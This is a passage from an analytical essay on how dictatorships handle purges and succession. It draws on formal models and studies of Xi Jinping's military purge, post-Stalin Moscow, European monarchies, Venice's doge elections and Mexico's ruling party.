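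So the fear of being next holds a group together, as it does for the group of three in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, only if threatened people can act together, through an assembly or some other means. The Convention gave the deputies a way to do this in July 1794, but a place to meet was not enough, since they had also had one in April, when they let Danton die. They acted against Robespierre once the military danger had eased and many of them felt personally threatened.

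### Loyal subordinates or competent ones

A purge also creates vacancies, and the people who fill them affect how well the state works afterwards. Egorov and Sonin's survey of economic research on dictatorship, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), sets out a model of why rulers often choose less competent people.

In the model, a dictator faces a threat that is either weak or serious, and relies on a lieutenant to tell him which. Defending against a weak threat wastes money. A serious threat will overthrow the dictator only if the lieutenant changes sides. The lieutenant recognises every serious threat but only a share λ of weak ones, and λ measures his competence. When he thinks a threat is serious, he can accept a bribe from the dictator's enemies. If the enemies win, he keeps the bribe, and the fallen dictator cannot punish him. If the threat turns out to be weak, the dictator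 survives and inflicts a punishment of size *c*.

Let θ be the probability that a threat is weak. The lieutenant betrays the dictator if the bribe is larger than

*c*(1 − λ) · θ / (1 − θ).

With a punishment of 10 and equal chances of a weak or a serious threat, the formula gives these results:

| Share of weak threats he recognises | Chance that a threat he thinks serious really is | Bribe needed to win him over |
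|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 8 |
| 50% | 67% | 5 |
| 90% | 91% | 1 |

The incompetent lieutenant is loyal because he can't tell when it is safe to be disloyal. But with him, the dictator wastes resources on 80 percent of the weak threats, compared with 10 percent with a competent lieutenant. If four threats in five are serious, there are fewer false alarms for a competent lieutenant to prevent, and every bribe in the last column falls to a quarter of its size. An insecure dictator therefore has more reason to choose the incompetent one.

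Competence in this model means skill at judging threats to the ruler. A brilliant tank commander may be bad at this, so the model does not directly predict that a ruler will dismiss his best commanders. The evidence that Egorov and Sonin collect covers other kinds of competence too. They cite Bai and Zhou, who found that the purges in China's Cultural Revolution (1966–76) fell on the most competent members of the elite and that mediocre people replaced them. Mattingly studied 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army and found that when the regime worried less about foreign threats and more about domestic ones, it promoted fewer officers with combat experience and more who were politically loyal.

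According to another study in the survey, by Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, the Chinese Communist Party avoided this trade-off between loyalty and ability after Mao by rotating officials between jobs and promoting them from within. Shih, Adolph and Liu found instead that connections counted heavily at the very top. Both findings could be right if the party rewards ability in the provinces, where an able official is no danger to the leader, and values loyalty more in Beijing.

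### Striking while allies are weak

A leader may want to purge his allies when he most fears a coup, but that is also when they are best able to stage one in response. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. The army refused to obey the replacement, and within 17 hours it had taken over the government and arrested Sharif.

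Sudduth models the choice in two periods. Let *p*₁ be the chance that a coup would succeed now and *p*₂ the chance that one would succeed later if the leader did nothing. A purge takes time to work, because dismissed officers keep their influence for a while and the new appointees need time to establish themselves. A purge of size *c* therefore lowers only the later chance, to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The allies tolerate it as long as their later chance is no worse than their present one, so the largest purge they will accept is

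*c* = *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1.

Suppose a coup would have a 20 percent chance of succeeding today and a 50 percent chance in two years. The leader can carry out a purge large enough to bring the later chance down to 20 percent. His allies see what he is doing but don't revolt, because a revolt today would be no more likely to succeed than one in two years. If the chance were instead 50 percent today and 20 percent later, they would revolt immediately, whether or not he purged any of them.

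This differs from Svolik's account, in which a leader gets away with power grabs because his allies fail to notice them. Sudduth replies that purges are usually public. Saddam Hussein announced the names of suspected officers in front of their colleagues, and Kim Jong Un dismissed his uncle at a party meeting. A public purge can even help the leader, since it warns everyone else against backing the loser.

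To test the idea, Sudduth collected news reports on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Sudduth defined a purge as a leader dismissing, replacing or demoting officers, or civilian heads of the security forces, who might threaten him. The definition excluded dismissals for incompetence and the punishment of officers who had fought against the leader's own coup. Purges occurred in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or one in ten. In 303 of those 320, the leader purged people other than associates of the government he had replaced.

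The test relies on the period just after a successful coup. Officers have just seen that the new leader has enough armed support to take power, so few will risk opposing him until that information is out of date. As the theory predicts, leaders who had taken power by coup were less likely than other new dictators to be overthrown during roughly their first three years, and more likely to purge during roughly their first six. Gaafar Nimeiry, who seized power in Sudan in 1969, dismissed three of the officers who had put him in power. One of them, Major Hashem al-Atta, attempted a coup in 1971, but other officers refused to join him and Nimeiry had him executed.

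New coup leaders might instead be safe in their first years because they purge so much, rather than purging because they are safe. Sudduth's second test finds more purges when a leader's coup risk is below his country's usual level, but this doesn't rule out the other explanation, because the test estimates that risk partly from how the leader took power and how long he has ruled. The study also examines when leaders purge, but doesn't measure how much longer they last because of it.

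Leaders who had purged before were more likely to purge again. This is some evidence that a purge doesn't solve the leader's problem, although it may only reflect that some rulers are more suspicious than others.

### Who gets purged

Later studies follow individual members of the elite. In *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, Goldring and Matthews (2021) assembled data on the civilians and officers who sat on the top ruling bodies of 16 regimes between 1922 and 2020. They found that dictators were significantly more likely to purge first-generation members, those who had entered the inner circle when the regime was founded.

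Goldring and Matthews argue that first-generation members, who shared the dangers of taking power with the dictator, are dangerous to him because of that experience, though it might also be expected to make him trust them. These members bargained for their posts when the dictator still needed them, filled their ministries with their own followers, and know from experience which colleagues they can rely on in a plot. Their successors receive posts on the dictator's terms. First-generation members are also harder to remove, but the dictator can choose when to act because he usually knows more than they do.

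The study also found moderate evidence that dictators preferred prison to other punishments, especially execution, when they purged first-generation members. A dismissed or exiled rival can keep plotting, and executing him may provoke his friends. Prison avoids both dangers. Stalin's mass shootings were unusual, but they fit Sudduth's view that leaders kill on that scale only when they no longer fear retaliation.

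Goldring and Matthews also describe research by Bokobza and colleagues, which found that cabinet ministers are more likely to lose their posts after a failed coup, particularly if those posts are senior. By then the leader knows whom to fear, and everyone else has seen that he can defeat a challenge.

These studies are hard to compare because researchers disagree on what a purge is, as The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators* explains. Some count only cases that end in prison or death, while others include demotions. Baturo and Olar complain that existing measures do not separate purges from ordinary reshuffles. If many recorded purges are minor, the data will make a serious attack on a leader's colleagues look safer for him than it is.

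The finding about founders applies to every member of a new junta, because all of them belong to the first generation. The men who seized power together are therefore the most likely victims of a purge.

### China's Central Military Commission since 2023

China's leader, Xi Jinping, chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. He has removed five of the seven members the party appointed in October 2022. The Free Press Journal's *Xi Jinping Cleanses High Command* names them as Li Shangfu, Miao Hua, He Weidong, Liu Zhenli and Zhang Youxia. Li lost his post as defence minister in October 2023. The party suspended Miao, who ran the army's political work, in November 2024, and expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman, in October 2025.

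On 24 January 2026 the authorities announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking general, and Liu, the chief of the joint staff. They lost their seats on the state version of the commission on 28 August, as AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* reported. In September the party's leaders expelled them and sent their cases to military prosecutors. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), the official account, accuses them of disloyalty, forming cliques and taking huge bribes in return for promotions.

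The only remaining member besides Xi is Zhang Shengmin, who oversees discipline in the armed forces. The Central Committee promoted him to the Politburo on 29 October, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

The purge reaches far below the commission. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, built a database of generals and lieutenant generals. According to KEYT's report on the findings, 36 have been officially purged since 2022 and another 65 are missing or may have been purged, which together affected 52 percent of the army's 176 top posts. LB.ua's *У Китаї понад чверть членів Центрального комітету не зявилися на пленум* (2026) reports that the party expelled 33 members of the Central Committee at the October meeting, and that only 279 of the original 376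 full and alternate members attended. Those 33 are about 9 percent of the original membership, whereas Stalin had 70 percent of his Central Committee shot.

Analysts disagree about why Xi purged senior officers. Joel Wuthnow, writing in China Leadership Monitor, studied the careers of more than three dozen senior officers dismissed since July 2023. He concluded that Xi mainly wanted to clean up the leadership and make the army readier for war, and that factional politics mattered less. Tang (2026), in *Zhang Youxia's Differences with Xi Jinping Led to His Purge*, reads the official statements as evidence of a policy dispute. In this account, Zhang's training schedule did not fit Xi's 2027 deadline for being able to invade Taiwan, and Zhang sometimes openly resisted Xi's orders.

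ISDP's *Command without Trust* treats the affair as a power struggle that Xi won, but leaves open whether he acted from strength or after a period of vulnerability. MP-IDSA's *Xi Jinping, the Chinese Military and the Struggle for Power* notes that Zhang was a family friend and one of Xi's closest confidants, and that no concrete proof of a rift has emerged. The army's newspaper did accuse Zhang of undermining the system that gives the commission's chairman final authority. That charge is consistent with a power struggle, but Zhang could also have drawn it by arguing about training schedules.

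These motives can overlap. An officer who sells promotions weakens the army and also builds his own following, so a leader who wants a better army and one who fears a rival would both remove him. We cannot tell from the public evidence which motive was at work, and all of that evidence comes from a government that benefits from calling the people it purges corrupt.

The effect on the army is equally uncertain, and only a war or a major operation would test it. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, in CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, calls the commission "organizationally decapitated" and notes that its surviving general has spent his career on discipline and personnel, not operations. Zhang Youxia had fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam, which few serving officers have done, so his removal looks like a choice of loyalty over competence. But if officers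 had been buying their promotions, removing them could raise the overall standard. Mitter and Li (2026) accept that the purge may be destabilising in the short term but question whether it must weaken the army, pointing to a new generation of generals.

The purge has left fewer people who could restrain Xi, who had already moved China away from the collective leadership it developed after Mao. The Lowy Institute's *Purging the generals confirms Xi’s absolute power* describes it as further proof that power has passed to one man. No coup followed in the nine months after January. Sudduth's theory would predict this if Xi struck when his generals could not resist. The Lowy Institute article also raises the question of whether the remaining officers would dare to give him frank advice about a war. If they would not, Xi could be safe from his generals and still order an invasion that they expect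 to fail.

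## What happens when the founder dies or is removed?

Xi Jinping began his third term as party leader in October 2022, aged 69, without naming a successor. Even a ruler who has beaten all his rivals grows old, and his supporters have to think about who will come next. A group that held together only because one man dominated it may fall apart when he dies. If that usually happened, few personal dictatorships would outlast their founders, and the infighting argument would be right about regimes as well as leaders.

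### Why naming an heir is dangerous

The political scientist John Herz described the ruler's dilemma in 1952, and Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, set out both halves of it. If the ruler names nobody, his supporters expect a struggle after his death. Each knows that the winner may get rid of the losers, so they prepare while the ruler is still alive, and the boldest may attempt a coup. They also have less reason to stay loyal to an ageing man if nobody can promise that the next ruler will keep rewarding them.

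Naming an heir removes that uncertainty but creates what Herz called the crown-prince problem. Ambitious officials attach themselves to the heir because they expect him to hand out jobs soon. He also has a motive to take power early, because the ruler may live for decades or change his mind.

*After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) describes how Nursultan Nazarbayev's attempt to manage his own succession in Kazakhstan went wrong. In March 2019, after 29 years in power, he handed the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev but kept real authority as chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of the chairmanship and had the intelligence chief, a Nazarbayev ally, arrested. The rest of the elite rushed to declare their loyalty to Tokayev. Choosing an heir can also turn other people against the ruler. Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe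 in 2017 after he appeared to be clearing the way for his wife, Grace. Most dictators avoid these risks by not naming an heir.

Gordon Tullock thought that the safest heir was a son, because a much younger man can wait and still have many years to rule. Suppose, for simplicity, that the ruler is 60, that everyone lives to 75, and that an heir cares only about how many years he will rule. A son of 35 will rule for 25 years if he waits and 40 if he seizes power now, so he should attempt a coup only if its chance of success is above 25/40, or 62.5 percent. A brother of 57 will rule for three years if he waits and 18 if he seizes power now, so a chance above 17 percent is enough for him. The ruler's supporters also prefer the son, because he will be able to reward them for much longer.

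The son will wait only if he trusts that he will inherit. If he sees a one-in-five chance that his father will replace him, waiting is worth 20 years instead of 25, and his threshold drops to 50 percent. Under primogeniture, the rule that the oldest son inherits, the chance of being replaced is small because the father cannot easily choose anyone else.

But a father who cannot replace his heir may feel more threatened by him. *Last step to the throne*, a game-theoretic study of rulers and their successors, finds that a fixed order of succession can make conflict more likely for this reason. It also finds that the two are most likely to clash in the middle of their relationship, because the ruler becomes less tolerant as the heir grows stronger but has less reason to replace him once his own death is near.

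### European monarchs, 1000 to 1800

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs in 42 European states. In the year 1000, most of these states either elected their kings, usually from a single royal family, or followed agnatic seniority, under which the crown passed to the ruler's oldest brother before any of his sons. Primogeniture spread later. They counted a monarch as deposed if his own subjects murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

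| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign | Average age gap between monarch and successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

There were about 0.7 depositions per 100 years of rule under primogeniture, 4.0 under election and 6.3 under agnatic seniority. These rates are the share of monarchs deposed divided by the length of the average reign. Other changes over the same eight centuries, such as the rise of parliaments, could explain part of the difference. After controlling for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, Kokkonen and Sundell still estimate that primogeniture cut a monarch's risk of deposition by about 63 percent compared with election.

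Perhaps only kings who were already strong could impose primogeniture. To reduce this problem, the study also compared each state only with itself at other times, and estimated a 66 percent reduction. This comparison relies on the 12 states that changed their rules. It removes permanent differences between states such as France and Serbia, but a king might still have adopted primogeniture just as his own position was improving. The coding may also favour primogeniture. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a succession law only if at least one heir had taken the throne under it and survived his first year, which excludes any law that failed immediately.

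Agnatic seniority did worst even though everyone knew who came next, so a ruler seems to be safer with no clear heir than with one nearly his own age. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were also four to six times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by sons. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a brother who overthrows the king thereby becomes his successor.

Primogeniture sometimes put a child or an incompetent on the throne. At first, states that adopted it lost more monarchs to foreign enemies, and this disadvantage became an advantage only after two or three centuries. But of the 19 states that practised primogeniture throughout their existence, foreign conquest ended only one, the Kingdom of Mallorca. None of the 11 states that kept to election or agnatic seniority survived to 1800, and foreign invaders conquered nine of them.

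A ruler's death could also endanger the kingdom. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) studied 28 states over 800 years, focusing on monarchs who died naturally because the timing of such deaths has little to do with politics. It found that successions substantially increased the risk of civil war and that primogeniture reduced that risk. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* summarises a later book with similar results for 27 monarchies, where primogeniture was also associated with longer-lasting dynasties.

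### Sons and vice-presidents

Few modern dictatorships have a law that passes power to the ruler's son. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2007), by the political scientist Jason Brownlee, covers 258 rulers since the Second World War who were not monarchs and had held power for at least three years. Hereditary succession was a realistic possibility for only 22 of them. The most important factor in those cases was whether the ruler took power before or after his party was founded. Seven rulers took power before the party existed. Five of them groomed a son, and all five sons took office. In the other 15 cases the party came first, and only three sons succeeded.

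This supports Tullock's view that elites may accept a son to avoid a fight. A party that has already chosen one leader has a way of choosing another, so its members don't need the son. Without such a party, the son may be the only candidate everyone expects the others to accept. The crown-prince problem suggests that relatives of the ruler's own generation are more of a threat to him than a son is. Hafez al-Assad of Syria, for example, survived a coup attempt by his brother Rifaat in the early 1980s and sent him into exile.

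Hereditary succession is too rare to explain how most dictatorships transfer power. Meng (2021) argues in *Winning the Game of Thrones* that constitutional rules matter more, especially rules naming the vice-president as successor. A vice-president controls money and appointments, which discourages other factions from challenging him when the ruler dies. In Meng's data on African autocracies, regimes with such a rule were more likely to have peaceful transitions, but naming a successor who had no power base of his own did not help.

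An heir strong enough to take over peacefully could also seize power early, which is the crown-prince problem again. Meng replies that a good succession rule also makes coups less likely. Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein similarly argue in *Countering Coups* (2017) that elites who expect an orderly succession have less reason to seize power first. But the cause could run the other way, as it could with legislatures, since a ruler who fears a coup may refuse to appoint a deputy.

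*Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond* (Goldring and Ward, 2025) describes how a ruler can strengthen his heir without changing any law. The ruler builds a group of supporters for the heir from outside the existing inner circle. Once in office, the heir relies on this group while he pushes his predecessor's associates aside, and later he turns on some of the group too. Goldring and Ward trace this pattern through both of North Korea's successions, from Kim Il Sung to Kim Jong Il in 1994 and from Kim Jong Il to Kim Jong Un in 2011. A member of the elite may therefore lose his post, or his life, a few years after a smooth succession.

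### When a dictator dies in office

In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied how often regimes survive their leader's natural death. They give the main figures in a Good Authority article, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*. Seventy-nine autocrats died in office between 1946 and 2012. Their regimes were still in power the following year in 87 percent of cases, and five years later in 76 percent. After other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43 and 32 percent.

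An earlier article by the same researchers, *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, put the survival rate at 92 percent, a difference of about four regimes. The later figure of 87 percent is safer to use. It means that roughly one regime in eight fell within about a year of its leader's death.

Some of those regimes would have fallen anyway. If the risk of collapse were constant and half of regimes fell within 14 years, the median from Geddes and colleagues, about 95 percent would survive one year and 78 percent would survive five. By this rough baseline, a leader's death more than doubles the risk of collapse in the first year, but about as many regimes survive five years as would be expected without it. The comparison probably understates the effect of a death slightly, because regimes whose leaders die in office tend to be sturdier than average.

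A leader's death seldom leads to democracy. When a death did bring down a regime, a new autocracy replaced it in 70 percent of cases, so only about 4 percent of all the deaths led to democracy within a year. By the same calculation, about 26 percent of other exits from office did.

Regimes survive a leader's death much more often than his removal, partly because the removals include revolutions, which remove the leader and the regime together. Some of the regimes that "failed to survive" a removal therefore fell in the same event. Good Authority also reports that coups occurred in 6 percent of the years in which a leader died and 32 percent of those in which he left some other way. The second figure presumably includes the coups that removed him.

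Elites also want different things after a removal than after a death. Somebody organised most of the removals, which is a sign that powerful people or large crowds had turned against the government. When a leader dies, the people around him are those who kept supporting him, and they can usually keep their positions if they agree on a replacement.

Suppose four senior men each receive 10 a year from the regime. If they fight over the succession, the winner gets 30, the others get nothing, and the remaining 10 is lost in the struggle. With equal chances, each man expects 7.5 from fighting, so he prefers to accept any colleague who will leave him in his post. But he would rather fight than accept a candidate he thought had an even chance of purging him, since accepting would be worth only 5. The four therefore have reason to unite against any candidate they all fear and to settle quickly on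 one who seems safe to each of them.

The sample also leaves out rulers who were too weak to stay in office until they died. Autocrats who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways. If an ailing dictator's supporters abandon him early, his exit counts as a removal. In 1987 Tunisia's prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had doctors declare President Habib Bourguiba unfit to govern and took his place. Bourguiba lived until 2000. A struggle brought on by a ruler's expected death can be over before he dies, and the figures for deaths in office don't include it.

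According to Good Authority, 22 percent of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed after the leader's death, compared with 6 percent of those with stronger institutions. Recent protests or coups also raised the risk. Researchers disagree about how much a ruling party helps. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz regard a strong party as one of the main protections against collapse. But Anne Meng's study of successions worldwide between 1946 and 2015, as reported by NES, found that having a ruling party does not strongly predict a peaceful succession. Both claims can be true if many ruling parties exist mainly in name.

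Even in the fragile group, nearly four regimes in five outlived the leader. *After Putin* looks at what follows long rule more generally, using data on 181 leaders who governed between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchs. When leaders who had been in power for 20 years or more left office for any reason, the same regime continued in 45 percent of cases, a new autocracy took over in 31 percent, and democracy followed in 24 percent. Democracy followed in 48 percent of cases when the leader had been in power for less than 20 years. It followed in only 8 percent when a long-serving leader was a personalist ruler and had reached 65, although this must be a small group. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think long-serving rulers leave little for democrats to build on, because they have spent decades weakening institutions and driving out capable officials. Repression does tend to ease in the five years after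 these rulers leave.

### Moscow, 1953 to 1964

Stalin died on 5 March 1953 without an heir, and his colleagues divided his powers within days. Georgy Malenkov became prime minister. Lavrentiy Beria took charge of a merged ministry that ran both the ordinary and the secret police. Nikita Khrushchev soon became the senior party secretary. All three sat on the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called.

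Beria could purge his colleagues as Stalin had, and he had the files to justify it. The other leaders disagreed about a great deal, but each could imagine surviving under any of the others except Beria. Khrushchev and Malenkov secretly organised them against him. They needed the army, because the police answered to Beria. On 26 June a group of officers, including Marshal Georgy Zhukov, walked into a Presidium meeting and arrested him. A special court condemned him on 23 December, and a general shot him the same day.

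Malenkov and Khrushchev then competed for the leadership. Khrushchev had the stronger base because he had inherited Stalin's influence over the provincial party secretaries, many of whom sat on the Central Committee. The Presidium forced Malenkov to resign as prime minister in February 1955 but let him remain a member.

In June 1957 Malenkov joined Vyacheslav Molotov, Lazar Kaganovich and others in trying to remove Khrushchev. The group included seven of the 11 full members of the Presidium. Khrushchev refused to go, arguing that only the Central Committee, which had elected him, could dismiss him. Zhukov provided military aircraft to fly its members to Moscow. The committee backed Khrushchev and removed Malenkov, Molotov and Kaganovich from the leadership. Four months later Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov too, although Zhukov had helped him stay in power.

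None of the men who lost to Khrushchev in 1957 was killed for it. Malenkov went to manage a power station in Kazakhstan, and Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia. Egorov and Sonin point out that executing predecessors or purging challengers raises the stakes for everyone if the regime later falls. Khrushchev's leniency made defeat less frightening, which gave his enemies less reason to fight to the end but also made challenging him less risky.

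The next challengers had learned from 1957. Leonid Brezhnev and his allies, most of whom owed their careers to Khrushchev, sounded out members of the Central Committee beforehand and had the head of the KGB, the security service, on their side. In October 1964 they called Khrushchev back from a holiday on the Black Sea, and the committee that had saved him seven years earlier approved his removal. He lived on a state pension until his death in 1971.

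Over 11 years the group killed one of its leading members, demoted several more and overthrew two leaders, yet the party stayed in power for another 27 years. The fighting stayed inside the Presidium and the Central Committee. None of the losers called on the public to protest, perhaps because a popular revolt would have endangered them as well as the winners.

The division at the top may have weakened Soviet control abroad. East German workers rose against their government nine days before Beria's arrest, after Moscow had abruptly changed its policy there. Hungarians rebelled in 1956. The Soviet army still obeyed the leadership in Moscow, regardless of which faction was ahead, and crushed both revolts.

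### Vietnam and Syria in 2024

Vietnam's most powerful leader in decades, Nguyen Phu Trong, died in office on 19 July 2024. He had led the Communist Party since 2011 and had taken a third term despite its usual limit of two. Much of the fight to succeed him took place before he died. Between January 2023 and May 2024, an anti-corruption campaign forced out two presidents and the chairman of the National Assembly. The public security ministry, under To Lam, carried out many of the investigations. To Lam became president in May 2024 and party leader on 3 August, and a party congress re-elected him in January 2026. Trong may have wanted the campaign for its own sake, but it removed several of To Lam's potential rivals.

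Syria's Assad regime had one leader die in office and another overthrown. When Hafez al-Assad died in June 2000, parliament lowered the minimum age for a president from 40 to 34, the age of his son Bashar, who took over within weeks. *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy* recounts that Bashar first eased controls on the press and released political prisoners, but powerful figures from his father's time blocked further change. He ruled for 24 years, more than half of them during a civil war. In late November 2024, rebels led by Ahmed al-Sharaa began an offensive in the north. Most of the army did not fight for long, and on 8 December Assad fled to Russia and his government collapsed. In January 2025 the rebel commanders named al-Sharaa interim president.

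## Which small ruling groups lasted, and how?

Between 1268 and 1797 the nobles of Venice elected 75 doges, or heads of state, about one every seven years. None of them made himself a dictator. The Assads in Syria, by contrast, had one succession in 54 years. Venice and several shorter cases are evidence against the view that infighting soon ends rule by a few.

### Venice, 1297 to 1797

Early doges of Venice often passed the office to their relatives. Puga and Trefler's *International Trade and Institutional Change* describes how merchants who had grown rich on trade with the eastern Mediterranean ended this practice. From 1032, doges could no longer appoint their successors. After a mob killed Doge Vitale Michiel II in 1172, the leading families set up an elected assembly, the Great Council. Each new doge swore an oath listing things he must not do, such as presiding over cases against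 himself, and the council lengthened the list at every election.

At first, families moved in and out of the council. Of the 162 families with seats in the early 1260s, 47 had lost them by the mid-1290s, and 50 new families had gained seats. A law of February 1297 made it easy for recent members to keep their seats and hard for anyone else to get one. By 1323 a man could join only if his father and grandfather had been members.

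The established families also let in people who might otherwise have fought them. Of the 257 families in the council in 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the closing, and the membership had grown from about 415 to about 950. In the next decade the nobles reserved the most profitable trade for themselves. Commoners took part in 27 percent of the surviving contracts for financing trading voyages from 1310 to 1323, but in only one of the 34 that survive from 1324 to 1342. A noble who helped overthrow the system would have risked that privilege.

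Some of those shut out resisted. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and 11 associates forced their way into the council chamber, and the authorities hung their bodies in St Mark's Square. An armed revolt in June 1310 failed partly because a storm disrupted communication between two groups of rebels. Within a month the nobles had created the Council of Ten to hunt down the survivors. It became a permanent security committee with its own police. In time the Great Council elected the committee's members each year, nobody could serve two years running, and the committee's three heads changed every month.

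The doge held office for life, so the nobles took great care in choosing him. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2018) describes the procedure they used from 1268. The nobles drew 30 members of the Great Council by lot, then drew nine of those 30. These nine elected 40 nobles, each of whom needed seven of the nine votes. Twelve of the 40, chosen by lot, elected 25 men. Nine of those 25, also chosen by lot, elected 45. Eleven of those 45, again chosen by lot, elected the 41 men who chose the doge, who needed at least 25 of their votes. No committee could include two members of one family.

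Choosing electors by lot made it hard to know whom to bribe, and requiring large majorities forced rivals to bargain. Suppose one faction has 60 percent of the Great Council and another has 40 percent. The larger faction will have the seven of the first nine electors it needs to choose the next committee only about 23 percent of the time, and the smaller one about 3 percent. In the remaining 74 percent of cases, neither can choose the committee alone.

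Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, calculate that in a council of 480, a minority of 138 was more likely than not to force such a negotiation at some stage. They also calculate that if a winning doge shared a fixed reward among his supporters, the best faction to join would have about three quarters of the council, so the rules encouraged broad alliances. Both results assume two disciplined factions whose members never change sides.

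Doges elected this way served an average of 6.9 years, compared with 11.4 for those before 1268, probably because the electors preferred old men. The longest-serving, Francesco Foscari, held office for 34 years until the Council of Ten forced him to resign in 1457.

Marino Faliero, elected in 1354, tried to escape these limits by plotting with a group of commoners to kill leading nobles and make himself prince. Some of the conspirators warned nobles they wanted to spare, and the news reached the Council of Ten. The Ten brought in twenty other nobles to share responsibility for the verdict and had Faliero beheaded in the doge's palace on 17 April 1355, about seven months after his election.

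Whether Venice counts as a small ruling group depends on who is counted. The Great Council, which eventually had more than 2,000 members, was far larger than any junta but still a tiny share of the people Venice ruled. The day-to-day leadership was much smaller. The Council of Ten met with the doge and his six councillors, 17 people in all. Puga and Trefler report that as few as twenty families controlled the Ten in the fourteenth century.

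But the Great Council could discipline the Ten. A few leading families dominated the Ten through its extra members. In 1582 the Great Council refused to elect those members, and the Ten soon lost its control over finance and foreign policy. Venice shows that a small committee can govern for a very long time when a thousand or more people can replace its members. It is much weaker evidence that 17 people could have lasted on their own. The republic ended in May 1797, when Napoleon's army threatened the city and the Great Council voted to abolish itself.

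### A president for six years

The party that Plutarco Calles founded governed Mexico from 1929 to 2000. The constitution of 1917 had banned re-election, but Álvaro Obregón's supporters changed it so that he could return to office. After Obregón was assassinated in 1928, Calles publicly promised not to seek another term. The party restored a complete ban in 1933. From 1934, 11 presidents in a row served six years each and then left office.

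The political scientist Beatriz Magaloni explains in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* why such a rule matters. In her model, an ally first chooses between staying loyal and building a conspiracy. The dictator then decides whether to reward him, and the ally decides whether to rebel. A loyal ally has no conspiracy to rebel with, so the dictator gains by giving him nothing. Rewarding a dangerous ally doesn't help either, because he can take the reward and rebel anyway. Allies who foresee this have a reason to start conspiring early.

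A party can solve the problem if it controls who gets which job and its members expect it to last. In an invented example, the presidency is worth 100 to an ally. A plot has a 30 percent chance of success, and he loses 15 by plotting, whether or not he succeeds. Plotting is therefore worth 15 to him, and loyalty without a party is worth nothing. If the party gives him a 40 percent chance of a career in lesser offices worth 50, loyalty is worth 20, and he stays. If the leader purges so many people that the chance falls to 20 percent, loyalty is worth only 10, and he plots.

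The ban on re-election means that an ambitious minister can hope to become president without a fight, and it makes the presidency worth less to anyone who seizes it. If six years in office are worth 60 instead of 100, the plot in the example is worth only 3. The second effect depends on other people enforcing the ban, since a general who takes power by force may not feel bound by it.

The rule gave rivals only a chance at the presidency. Magaloni notes that the outgoing president, who largely chose his successor, had to make the strongest contenders believe they each had a good chance. Those who were passed over could stay in politics and hope that their allies would do better under the next president.

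Magaloni also compares how long different types of dictatorship lasted between 1950 and 2000. Half of the military regimes ended within five years, and fewer than 10 percent survived ten years. About 95 percent of single-party regimes survived ten years, and half survived about thirty. Where the ruling party allowed other parties to compete, as in Mexico, about 75 percent survived ten years and half survived twenty.

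Her figures probably understate how long parties kept power, because a single-party regime counts as ended once it admits other parties to the legislature, even if the same people still govern. The figures also don't show that parties caused the difference. Magaloni says the theory does not explain where strong parties come from, and Boix and Svolik point out that Mexico's balance of power was older than its party.

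### China after Mao

China's leaders adopted similar devices after Mao Zedong died in 1976. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, blamed the disasters of Mao's rule on the concentration of power in one man's hands. *China in Xi's "New Era"* (Shirk, 2018) says that Deng and his colleagues introduced fixed terms and retirement ages, moved authority from the party to government ministries, and made the party's committees meet regularly. *The 18th Central Committee Leadership with Comrade Xi* (Miller) adds that they restored the party Secretariat in 1980 and gradually revived the small groups that coordinated policy. Members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the innermost ruling body, each took charge of a field.

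The results looked impressive for a while. Jiang Zemin gave up the party leadership in 2002, and his successor, Hu Jintao, retired on schedule in 2012. As late as 2016, *Chinese Politics in the Xi Jinping Era* argued that these institutional changes went much further than outsiders generally recognised.

But the rules were weakest at the top. Written rules limited most officials to two five-year terms in the same post, but set no limit for the party's general secretary. The retirement age for top leaders was an unwritten norm set by the winners of disputes. Shirk writes that Jiang set it at 70 in 1997 to remove a rival, Qiao Shi, and exempted himself although he was 71. In 2002 the leaders lowered it to 68 to force out another senior figure, Li Ruihuan. Deng himself had helped bring down two party leaders, in 1987 and 1989, without holding the top post in the party or the state.

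Xi Jinping began dismantling the system well before 2018. By the end of his first term he chaired eight of the party's policy groups, and in 2017 he broke with precedent by not promoting a successor. For that year's party congress he also used interviews, many of which he held himself, instead of the informal polls in which the Central Committee had expressed its preferences.

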